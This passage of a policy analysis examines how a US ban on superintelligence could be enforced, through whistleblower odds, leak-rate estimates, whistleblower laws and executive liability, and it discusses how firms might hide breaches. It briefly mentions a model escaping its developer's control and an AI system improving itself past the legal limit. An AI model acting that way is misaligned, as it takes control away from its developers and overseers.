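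McBarnet found some signs of the same caution under Britain's accounting rules. The regulator David Tweedie compared the new system to a cross-eyed javelin thrower, who might not win but would keep the crowd nervous. She thinks this uncertainty may have discouraged some schemes, but warns that a power soon stops deterring people if nobody uses it.

A reader commenting on Crooked Timber's *Badminton, taxes, regulation …. and the people's justice* (2012) says Australia ended a flourishing tax avoidance industry with a general rule against avoidance, backdated laws and a change in how courts read statutes. That seems overstated, since McBarnet describes Australian officials still fighting artificial investment schemes around 2000. The United States also couldn't backdate a law that carries prison sentences, because its constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

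Cautious firms can also take precautions that do little good. Krawiec argues that treating companies harshly for lacking compliance programmes pushes even honest companies to buy more of these programmes than they need. A nervous AI developer might similarly hire more compliance staff but keep training the same models.

To keep well clear of what a law bans, a firm also needs other business that is clearly legal. A bank can drop a risky customer and keep the rest of its business. But if Reason is right that AI already on sale has some of the characteristics the bill would ban, a developer that wanted to be safe would have to withdraw its main products.

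## Employees who could report a breach

A developer that kept a superintelligence project secret from regulators, investors and customers would need people to build the system, and those people could read the code and the test results. In the Volkswagen case, regulators knew for more than a year that the cars polluted too much on the road, but they didn't learn why until an employee told them.

Employees are the main means of detecting hidden work. The chance of detection depends on how many people know about the project, how likely each is to report it, and whether a report reaches someone who will act.

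### How many people know

Let n be the number of people who know enough to recognise a breach, and q the chance that any one of them reports it in a given year. Each person stays silent with probability 1 − q. If they all decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose q is 0.1%, so that one insider in a thousand speaks up each year. The chance that at least one of them reports a breach in a given year is then about 39% with 500 insiders and about 5% with 50. Over two years, these chances rise to about 63% and 10%.

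In the earlier example, a developer worth $1,000 billion stood to gain $50 billion from a secret project, and the government and courts would punish one discovered breach in four. Suppose the project takes a year and only an employee's report could expose it. The expected penalty is about $98 billion with 500 insiders, so the developer obeys, but only about $12 billion with 50, which makes the breach profitable. The developer breaks even at about 223 insiders.

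### Estimates of how often people leak

Nobody has measured q for AI researchers. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated it for three American secrets that eventually came out, counting both accidental and deliberate leaks. He wanted to know whether a conspiracy as large as a faked moon landing could stay hidden.

1. For each secret, he took the largest number of people who might have known and the number of years before exposure.
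2. He assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out within that time.
3. He calculated the yearly chance per person that would produce those odds. With n people and t years, this is q = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/n).

The last column of the table applies his estimates to an AI project with 500 insiders.

| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Estimated q per year | Yearly chance of a leak among 500 people |
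|---|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld penicillin from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% | 0.2% |
| Unreliable forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.02% | 12% |

All three estimates are well below 0.1%. At the lowest estimate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5% chance of exposure. Employees would then be almost useless as a check on an AI company.

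But Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt, and this lowers q. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the true number could have been hundreds or even tens. Grimes's method gives any secret that lasted six years a yearly risk of exposure of just over a tenth, then divides that risk among the people counted. If 300 people knew about PRISM, q would be 0.04%, a hundred times his estimate. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts knew about the faulty tests, q would be 0.4%.

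Robbins also objects that Grimes used only three cases, none of which involved a small group or a secret that was kept. Leaving out kept secrets makes q look too high, as Grimes concedes it might be. His estimates therefore have large errors in both directions, and nobody knows which is larger. A q of 0.1% is a round number chosen for convenience from somewhere in the middle of a very wide range.

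Grimes's paper also contains a mathematical mistake. For groups that shrink over time, his curves show a decline in the chance that the secret has already come out, which is impossible, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*. Grimes accepted the point, and *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* sets out a version of the model that allows for changes in group size. The mistake doesn't affect the results for groups of constant size.

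The FBI case also shows that a report may achieve nothing if it goes to the wrong person. Frederic Whitehurst, the scientist who exposed the faulty tests, had spent years writing hundreds of letters about them to his superiors, who ignored him. In the Tuskegee study, people raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but the public didn't learn of the study until 1972. A superintelligence project might finish in much less time than that.

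### When colleagues all stay silent

The formula treats each employee's decision about whether to report as independent. In a real company, employees hear the same explanation from the same managers, which makes it much more likely that no one will report a breach.

Suppose nine in ten developers convince everyone on a secret project that it is lawful, so nobody reports it. At the tenth, staff are suspicious and each has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year. The average chance per insider, q, is still 0.1%. But with 500 insiders at each developer, the average chance of a report is about 10%, rather than the 39% it would be if every insider independently had a 0.1% chance. Adding more insiders barely raises it, because where everyone believes the project is lawful, the chance is zero however many people know.

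Colleagues can also make an employee more likely to report a breach. An engineer with doubts may speak up after finding that a colleague shares them, and several people who come forward together are harder to dismiss as cranks.

The formula also gives everyone the same chance of reporting, q, though some people are much more likely to report than others. One person with a 30% chance of reporting adds as much to the risk of exposure as 356 people with a 0.1% chance each. A company that plans to break the law can therefore protect itself better by leaving out a few outspoken people than by halving the team. But it may guess wrong about who they are, and people can change their minds once they see what the system does.

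Finally, n includes only people who understand what they see. Someone who maintains the cooling system doesn't count, nor does an engineer who sees a large training run but doesn't know how capable the resulting model is.

### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

Employees do report corporate fraud, though they expose only a minority of cases. In a 2010 Journal of Finance study of whistleblowers, Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets above $750 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. Outsiders or individual employees exposed 152 of the cases, and the companies themselves revealed the rest.

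| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short-sellers | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Financial analysts account for most of the remainder. Banks exposed none.

The table probably understates the role of employees, because an employee may have tipped off a journalist or short-seller. It also leaves out undetected frauds. Employees would matter even more in exposing a secret AI project, because several of the other groups in the table would have little evidence. A short-seller can find fraud by comparing a company's accounts with industry trends, but published accounts don't show what a model can do.

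*Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a secret "defectible" if insiders have much to gain and little to lose by revealing it. By that standard, most corporate fraud is not defectible for employees. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee who revealed the fraud, that person alleged being fired, forced out or given significantly different duties. Many told reporters that they wouldn't do it again. At least 37% of the employees hid their identities. A lawyer for an employee who exposed fraud at Xerox said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

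In about a third of cases, employees seem to have reported partly to avoid legal liability. The American ban bill would create a similar motive, since staff who take part would face prison and a ten-year ban from the industry. An engineer who had just learned of a forbidden project would have good reason to report it, but one who had worked on it for a year would have to confess to taking part. Competition authorities deal with this problem by sparing the first member of a cartel to come forward, and a superintelligence ban could do the same for employees.

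### Whether rewards increase reporting

Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues tested whether such rewards encourage employees to expose fraud by comparing healthcare with other industries. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often claim a reward, while employees in most other industries can't. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% elsewhere.

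Healthcare might differ in other ways, and Dyck and colleagues checked three of them.

- Employees in closely regulated industries might be more sensitive to wrongdoing, but those industries in general had no more employee whistleblowers than others.
- Healthcare companies might have fewer layers of management, so that more people see what executives do. Employees did report more often in flatter companies, but allowing for this didn't shrink the difference between healthcare and other industries.
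- Rewards might encourage false accusations. However, the share of shareholder lawsuits that courts dismissed or companies settled cheaply was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

The last check is weak because it covers shareholder lawsuits rather than employees' own claims. The comparison also depends on only 27 employee whistleblowers. But the gap between 41% and 14% is large, and the size of the payouts could plausibly explain it. Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though they waited five to ten years.

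Legal protection without a reward seems to do less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protection from retaliation, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that it changed how often employees exposed fraud. Their data end in 2004, so it may have been too early to tell.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) recommends a second reward programme, which covers violations of securities law, as a model for AI. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. That total shows that many people with useful information claim the money, but not how many would have reported without a reward.

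A similar reward for exposing a superintelligence project could be far more than almost any engineer would earn by staying silent. Ten percent of a $10 billion fine, for example, is $1 billion. But a percentage of the fine is worth nothing if the government dissolves the company without fining it, so the reward would have to come from confiscated assets or be a fixed sum. Large rewards would also attract weak claims, especially while nobody agreed on what counts as superintelligence. They would work better for a limit on computing power, because an employee could prove a breach with the records of a single training run.

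### Legal protection for AI staff

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already bars employers from punishing employees who tell a government agency or a manager about something they have reasonable cause to believe is illegal. Employees in California who reported a breach of a federal superintelligence ban would therefore have some protection from the day the ban took effect. This would apply even if the system they reported turned out not to be a superintelligence, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe it was.

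In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which added protections for AI staff. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that employees who deal with the risk of serious incidents may now report some dangers even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must be specific and substantial, with a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must also come from one of a few causes, such as a model escaping its developer's control. Until a ban exists, an employee worried about superintelligence would probably use this provision.

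The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company has to update the employee every month and tell its officers and directors, except any accused in the report, about reports at least once a quarter. If the directors had approved the forbidden work, though, a report would mainly alert them that an employee objected.

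The law has several other gaps.

- It doesn't protect contractors, whom AI companies often hire to look for dangerous abilities in new models. An analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators removed them from the bill.
- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower. The employee can also sue for damages, which might cost the company more.
- It covers only people whose employment contracts come under California law. A technician at xAI's data centres in Memphis or a Google DeepMind researcher in London would probably need to rely on other laws.
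- It protects reports to officials and managers, but not to newspapers.

The lack of protection for talking to newspapers matters most if the government does not want to enforce the ban. Investors and insurers could still punish the developer, but only if they heard about the breach, and an employee who told them through the press would risk dismissal. California's attorney general could receive a report but might have no power to enforce a federal ban.

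The European Union's rules are broader in some ways. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors and, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, family members. Covering family members would matter in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Act applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act itself. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, so it wouldn't obviously help someone in Paris who reported a breach of an American ban.

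No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill led by the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would do so and has sponsors from both parties. Under the bill, an employee who lost a job for warning Congress, the Justice Department or a manager could get it back, with double the lost pay. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still there according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* page, updated in June 2026.

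A broader draft bill would protect contractors as well as employees. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs for anyone punished for reporting a breach of federal AI law. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws aimed specifically at AI development. That could include parts of SB 53, though California's general protection for whistleblowers would still apply.

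Neither summary mentions a reward. Getting a job back is also of little use if the company no longer exists, so these remedies would help least when a whistleblower had exposed the most serious breach.

### Questioning staff directly

A regulator doesn't have to wait for someone to volunteer information. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, examines 28 ways to check whether people are doing AI research forbidden by a treaty between states. A national regulator could use most of them. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find secret projects, and says both would be straightforward to set up.

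He also suggests interviewing researchers. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to question staff. Interviews would probably raise q, because someone who would never call a regulator might still be unwilling to lie to one. If interviews raised q from 0.1% to 1%, the yearly chance of exposing a project with 50 insiders would rise from 5% to 39%. But American law lets people refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, so the regulator would probably have to offer immunity to those who had worked on the project.

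Scher also proposes that companies regularly submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, certifying that no forbidden research is taking place. He compares these with the financial reports that American chief executives must certify personally, with criminal penalties for lying. The statements would cost little, but he admits they would be ineffective against a highly competent cheat. If 50 people at a company of 2,000 knew about a secret project and the regulator picked five employees at random, the chance that any of them knew would be only 12%. Otherwise, all five could sign honestly while the project continued. If the company picked the five, it could choose only people who didn't know. Statements from the heads of research and computing would be more useful, since they could hardly claim ignorance later.

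Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to frontier AI research. The five main developers employ a large share of them, so a determined regulator could interview everyone likely to be involved in a breach. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts. A developer that feared a sting would have to be careful about whom it approached, which would slow its recruitment.

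### Loyalty, money and fear among AI staff

AI researchers have been unusually willing to criticise their industry in public. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2024 asking AI companies to let staff warn about risks without retaliation. In September 2026, some current employees endorsed the ban bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said in a statement of support that the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity" if development continues as it is, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. An employee who believes this has a much stronger motive to report a breach than one who discovers ordinary accounting fraud.

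But a company would keep these people away from a forbidden project. Six of the 13 who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, which suggests they feared the consequences of even a general warning. Staff can also be loyal to a chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. They weren't defending anything illegal, but a chief executive with that much support might easily persuade a team that a ban was foolish or didn't apply to them.

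Many researchers also joined these companies because they want to build very capable AI. Some think it would cure diseases, and some think a less careful rival will build it if they don't. A safety researcher could even convince himself to stay on a forbidden project to make it less dangerous. Volkswagen's engineers had no such moral justification for their software, and most of them still told no one outside the company.

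AI companies pay employees partly in shares, which gives them another reason to stay silent. Suppose an engineer holds $5 million of shares and thinks, as in the earlier example, that a reported breach has a one-in-four chance of ending in dissolution. By reporting it, the engineer would lose an average of $1.25 million in shares, before counting any damage to a career. The "corporate death penalty" therefore deters employees from reporting as well as the company from cheating. A smaller penalty that fell on executives would let other employees keep their jobs and savings, and might lead to more reports.

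Companies can also use contracts to discourage people from talking. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive secrecy and severance agreements makes current and former staff afraid to report. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and threatened to cancel their shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. California's SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, now bars any agreement that stops a covered employee from telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the state's AI rules. Employees who haven't read the law may still think such an agreement prevents them from reporting.

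A developer can limit how many employees know about a breach instead of making them promise silence. It might divide a project so that one team prepares data, another runs the computers and a third tests the model, while only a few managers see the whole project. But researchers who can't compare notes make slower progress and repeat one another's mistakes. The secrecy may also fail, because people who build AI are good at guessing what their colleagues are building.

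### Research that needs fewer people

Automation could make secrecy much easier. AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers and engineers, and Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A secret project currently needs both experts and computers, but he writes that it will need only the computers once AI systems can do the research.

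Under the reporting formula, exposure would become much less likely if automation reduced the number of insiders. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of reporting in a given year (q), a project with 500 insiders has a 39% chance of exposure each year, while a project with five has a 0.5% chance. For the smaller project to reach 39%, each of the five would need a 9.5% chance of reporting every year, and they would be the people the chief executive trusted most. If automation also shortened the project, they would have less time to change their minds.

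Some stages would be harder to do with few staff than others. Scher cites a study by Barnett which found that about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. A handful of people could supervise experiments that small almost anywhere. But many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would still have to test them on big clusters, where more staff might notice.

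Automated research would also leave records of what each AI system read, wrote and ran. Scher suggests using other AI systems to search a company's code for forbidden work, and he notes that people would object less to constant surveillance of machines than of researchers. Inspectors, or outside evaluators placed inside the company, would have to make sure the records were complete. An employee can tell them about an undeclared data centre, which a search of the company's declared computers would miss.

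## Personal liability of directors and officers

Even if AI systems did most of the work on a secret project, someone senior would have to order it and find the computers. The law can punish that person as well as the company, and the American ban bill would do so with a prison sentence. Delaware company law already lets shareholders sue directors and officers (senior managers such as the chief executive) who harm the company.

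### One executive's calculation

A company pays a fine out of its shareholders' money. An executive who owns 0.01% of the company therefore receives 0.01% of the gain from a breach and bears 0.01% of the fine, but she would serve any prison sentence herself.

Let a be the share of the company that she owns. As before, G is the company's gain from a breach, F is its loss if punishment comes, and p is the chance of that punishment. Let r be the chance that she goes to prison and J the most she would pay to avoid it. If she cares only about money and her freedom, she approves the breach if

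a × G > (p × a × F) + (r × J).

Without the last term, a cancels out and she makes the same choice as the company would.

Suppose again that a developer worth $1,000 billion has a project worth $50 billion and expects to settle for $10 billion if the government catches it. A director or officer with a $100 million stake in the company would gain $5 million from the project and lose $1 million from the settlement. Without a prison term, she would approve the project even if she knew the government would find out. If prison always accompanied the settlement, and she would give up her whole stake to avoid it, punishment would cost her $101 million and her break-even probability would be 5%. Dissolving the company produced the same figure in the earlier example, so a prison term would deter her as much as the "corporate death penalty".

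But her chance of punishment is probably lower than the company's, because prosecutors have to prove what she knew. If the company has a 10% chance of punishment and she goes to prison in a quarter of those cases, her expected loss is $2.6 million and she goes ahead.

A founder who owns 10% would receive $5 billion of the gain and pay $1 billion of the settlement. If he would pay $10 billion to stay out of prison, and prison again accompanies every settlement, his break-even probability is 45%. But he might pay far more, because prison would completely change his life, while an extra $5 billion hardly matters to someone who has $100 billion. If he too would give up his whole stake to avoid prison, his break-even probability falls back to 5%. A large holding therefore weakens the threat of prison only if the founder is unusually keen on getting richer.

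Strong convictions are a bigger problem. If the executive with the 0.01% stake would pay $20 million of her own money for her company to try to build superintelligence before a rival does, her gain rises to $25 million and her break-even probability to 25%. If she would pay $96 million, even certain imprisonment would not deter her. Sam Altman received no shares when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so at that point his choice would have depended almost entirely on how he weighed prison against his convictions.

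At least one founder has publicly disagreed with a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Dario Amodei's view, published on 30 November 2026, that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, and he asked Congress for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. These statements don't suggest that he would break a ban, but they do suggest that money would be a small part of his decision.

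### Delaware's duty of oversight

At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were all Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. If directors harm the company, shareholders can sue on its behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company.

The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting legal problems to them. He also thought that a claim that directors had breached this duty was possibly the hardest in company law for a shareholder to win.

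*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) shows why. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions. Delaware's Supreme Court held that shareholders must prove one of two things:

- the directors completely failed to set up any reporting system; or
- they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring clear warnings.

Either way, directors are liable only if they knew that they were neglecting their duty. AmSouth's board had a reporting system that failed, but the directors still won the lawsuit against them.

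Until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), directors faced little risk of liability if their company had a compliance department, even one that existed only on paper. Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive tests, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The court let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed because Blue Bell made a single product and its directors had no system of their own for learning whether it was safe. The case settled for $60 million.

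In 2021 another judge applied this reasoning to Boeing, whose board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 Max crashes. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. The McDonald's decision of January 2023 extended the duty to officers, within the areas they run. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that an officer can be liable for ignoring such signs, though he dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors a few weeks later.

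Courts still dismiss most oversight claims before hearing evidence. The odds have improved somewhat since *Marchand*. Within fifteen months of that decision, Delaware judges let at least four more of these suits proceed. Suits that survive dismissal usually settle, so directors almost never lose a final judgment. Meta shareholders, for example, sought $8 billion from Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former leaders, alleging that they had let Facebook break a 2012 privacy agreement with the federal government. The defendants settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

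A superintelligence ban would put a developer's board in much the same position as Blue Bell's, because the most important legal risk would concern the company's main product. Directors who had no way to learn what their models could do would be easy to sue. Under the McDonald's decision, a head of research who saw signs of forbidden training would also have a duty to report them upwards.

But the duty helps only after something has gone wrong. Shareholders have to hear about the breach and show that it cost the company money. They usually build their case on board papers, and in 2025 Delaware narrowed the range of documents they can demand. The duty also doesn't cover every developer. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Texas now lets many companies bar suits by shareholders who own less than 3%.

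### Breaking the law for profit

Oversight claims concern directors who failed to prevent a breach. Under a separate, simpler Delaware rule, directors may not knowingly cause the company to break the law, even if doing so would make money for shareholders.

The best-known statement of the rule comes from a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company. An explosion at one of its mines in 2010 killed 29 people after years of safety violations. Shareholders alleged that Massey's leaders had treated fines as a cost of doing business. Judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers" and that a director can't be loyal to a company by knowingly breaking the law to increase its profits.

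Under this rule, directors may not use Becker's comparison of gains and penalties to decide whether to obey the law. A board that valued a secret superintelligence project at $50 billion after expected penalties would still breach its duty by approving it. But shareholders must prove that the directors knew the company was breaking the law, which is difficult if the ban is vague. A board with a respectable legal opinion that its new model does not meet the ban's "most domains" test would probably be safe from liability.

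Massey's shareholders gained little from the ruling. They wanted the court to block a sale of the company, partly because the right to sue its directors would pass to the buyer. Strine thought they had a strong case against the directors but let the sale go ahead. In 2015 a federal jury convicted Massey's former chief executive, Don Blankenship, of conspiring to violate mine safety rules. The offence was a misdemeanour, and he received the maximum sentence of one year.

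### Officers who didn't know

American criminal law sometimes punishes executives who neither ordered a violation nor knew of it. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971 and evidence of them again in 1972. Park had left the problem to subordinates. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975), and he paid a $250 fine.

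Prosecutors using the responsible-officer doctrine must prove that a violation happened, that the defendant's position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it, and that he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. These cases are easier to win than fraud trials, but they are uncommon and the sentences are short. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, two executives of an Iowa egg company pleaded guilty as responsible officers and were each sentenced to three months in prison.

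Courts have applied the doctrine mainly to laws on food, medicines and pollution. A ban that used this standard would give a chief executive a strong reason to find out what every research team was doing. But judges would probably refuse to combine the standard with a 20-year sentence, because the Supreme Court treats a severe penalty as a sign that Congress meant to require a guilty mind.

### What "recklessly" would mean

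The ban bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason's analysis of the text of S. 5493. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove more than a director's or officer's authority, but they wouldn't have to prove knowledge. Tom's Guide reports the same standard and adds that it would also cover individuals who belong to no company. The sponsors' one-page summary doesn't describe the state of mind that prosecutors must prove.

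In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless only if they consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Office of Sen. Hawley's *Decoupling Americas Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a January 2025 bill, would ban trade in AI technology with China. It would reserve criminal penalties for a narrower group, people who act "willfully", which generally means that they know their conduct is illegal.

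The table compares how five rules would treat three executives whose company had built a forbidden system, assuming each rule applied to the ban.

| Rule | Knew the work was forbidden | Suspected it and chose not to check | Had no suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilful breach | Guilty | Possibly guilty | Not guilty |
| Reckless breach | Guilty | Guilty if the risk was substantial and unjustifiable | Not guilty |
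| Responsible officer | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless powerless to prevent it |
| Breaking the law for profit (Delaware) | Liable | Possibly liable | Not liable |
| Duty of oversight (Delaware) | Liable | Liable if there were clear warnings | Liable only for knowingly having no reporting system |

Recklessness is a useful standard for a ban on something hard to measure, because prosecutors would only have to prove that an executive saw a serious risk that her model was a superintelligence and carried on without a good reason. They wouldn't have to prove she knew it was one.

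The standard could also expose many executives to prosecution on the day the ban took effect. Reason points out that a single precursor characteristic would make a system illegal, and that the first listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. An Anthropic executive who had read this estimate could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk. She could still argue that "greatly" means more than a doubling, or that her lawyers had advised her that the model was legal.

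An executive might also say that nobody at the company decided to break the ban, because an AI system had improved itself past the limit. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, describes a similar problem in hacking law. A federal offence requires intentional or knowing access to a computer, which is hard to prove when an AI system acts in a way its developer did not foresee. The piece adds that a California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally liable for hacking incidents. Under the ban's standard, the defence would fail if the executive had let the system improve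 itself while aware that it might pass the limit.

### Evidence that personal liability changes behaviour

The closest existing model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company personally certify its financial reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the ban bill.

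In a 2008 study, the accounting scholars Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared how companies managed their reported profits before and after the Act. Companies can raise reported profits by changing accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. This practice had grown since 1987 and fell sharply after 2002. Over the same period, companies more often raised them through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These decisions waste money but are usually legal, and auditors have little reason to object to them.

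The study can't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the Act's other provisions or of executives' fear after Enron's collapse. The change in method still suggests that executives who face prison for one kind of conduct may look for a safer way to get a similar result. In AI, that would mean creative compliance, which a vague definition already encourages.

A second test used share prices. In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the leaders of 947 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found no significant reaction in the share prices of either the companies whose leaders did so or those whose leaders did not. Investors either already knew which accounts to trust or thought the signatures added nothing.

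Britain made senior bankers personally accountable in 2016. Each bank must name the manager responsible for each important area, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. When one of the regulators evaluated the scheme in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. Regulators have punished few people under the scheme. In an early case, they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but he kept his job.

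Britain also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through reckless misconduct, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Nobody appears to have faced trial for it. Few large British banks have failed since, but stricter rules on how much capital banks hold could explain that just as well.

Managers say they fear personal punishment more than fines on their company. In a 2007 survey for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, companies ranked criminal penalties as the strongest deterrent to forming a cartel, and ranked disqualification of directors above company fines. Britain had not yet convicted anyone of its cartel offence then. The threat of prison may frighten managers even before prosecutors use it, or managers may have given the answer they thought they should give.

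Nevada protects directors from nearly all personal liability unless they commit fraud or knowingly break the law. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to have to correct their accounts. But the law may not explain the difference, because companies choose where to incorporate and those with something to hide may prefer Nevada. On balance, the research suggests that personal liability makes executives more careful about the specific conduct the law names. No study measures whether it would stop executives from secretly pursuing a project they badly wanted.

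### Rare prosecutions and paid defences

Prosecutors often settle with a company and charge no individuals. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 federal agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which companies avoided conviction by promising to reform. Prosecutors charged individuals in only about a third of those cases, and most of the people charged were not top executives. At Boeing, the only person to face trial over the 737 Max was a technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. In the earlier example, the executive went to prison in a quarter of the cases in which her company was punished, which is a fairly high risk by past standards.

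Volkswagen is a partial exception. An American court sentenced one of its managers to seven years in prison. American prosecutors also charged its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

Companies can also protect their executives from the cost of a case. Delaware lets a company pay an officer's legal bills as they arise. The company can also reimburse a criminal fine, but only if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. An officer who consciously ignored a serious risk of breaking the ban would struggle to meet that test. Insurance for directors and officers covers some of what the company can't pay.

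A company can pay its staff in advance for the risk of prison. Suppose a manager has no shares, faces a 2.5% chance of prison and would pay $10 million to avoid a prison sentence. A bonus of $250,000 would compensate her for the risk. Bonuses for a hundred such managers would cost $25 million, or 0.05% of the $50 billion gain. The company's main difficulty would be making the offer, since an unexplained bonus is evidence and anyone who refused it could become a witness.

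### Boards that prefer not to know

Recklessness and the duty of oversight both depend on what people knew or suspected, so directors may decide it is safer to learn less. A developer's board could accept a short quarterly statement that all training is lawful. Executives could postpone tests that would reveal a forbidden ability, or have lawyers commission them so that the results stayed confidential.

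The criminal trial of Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, shows how well ignorance can work as a defence. HealthSouth had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion, and all five people who had served as its chief financial officer pleaded guilty. Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under Sarbanes-Oxley. He said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

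In a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. That standard would cover an executive who cancelled a test because she expected it to show a superintelligence, but not one who had never planned a test. A prosecutor might still prove that the second executive was reckless.

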